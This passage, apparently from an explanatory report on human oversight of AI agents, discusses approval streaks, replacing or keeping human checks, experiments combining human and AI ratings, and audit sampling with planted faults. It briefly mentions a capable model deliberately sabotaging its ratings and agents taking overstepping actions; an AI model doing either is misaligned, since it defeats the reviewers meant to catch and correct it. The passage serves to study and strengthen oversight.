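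Long streaks of approvals are easy to detect, but they don't necessarily mean that a developer has stopped checking. If 97% of an agent's requests deserve approval, a developer who judges every one correctly still has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. To tell whether the developer is checking, an auditor would have to look at what the developer approved, or plant a bad request among the good ones.

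### Removing the human check

Where people catch very little, a company could remove the human check and have them do something they do better. Anthropic's testers, for example, would have added almost nothing to the classifier's catch rate. But Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, which suggests people are more useful reviewing plans and high-stakes changes.

Jain and colleagues found that people could improve on an AI's ratings by rating only the sentences where its confidence was lowest, even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. The AI alone rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while people alone rated 80.6% correctly, even when several of them voted on each sentence. When people rated the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest and the AI rated the rest, the total rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people also saw search results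 and quotations.

Relieving people of routine checks doesn't necessarily make them better at the remaining ones. In Yan's experiment, participants did not block more of the overstepping actions when a model had already approved eight routine actions for them.

People who stop checking something also lose practice at it. The unaided accuracy of Jain's workers rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, probably because many had become more practised. People who no longer check can't see what the tool misses, either. When the AI and unaided people split the work, the combined ratings still contained about 205 errors. The published figures imply that about 125 of these were in sentences that the AI had rated confidently and no person had checked. Jain and colleagues could count these errors only because they already had reliable answers for every sentence. They also argue that people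 should stay involved because a more capable model might deliberately sabotage its ratings.

A company could help its reviewers stay in practice, and learn about some of the tool's misses, by having them check a random sample of the work the tool had passed without telling them its verdict. In Jain's experiment, a random sample of 100 of the AI's confident ratings would include about eight errors. But if only one change in 700 contains a serious fault, a sample of 100 changes has about an 87% chance of containing none. The company would have to plant serious faults to learn whether its reviewers could still find them.
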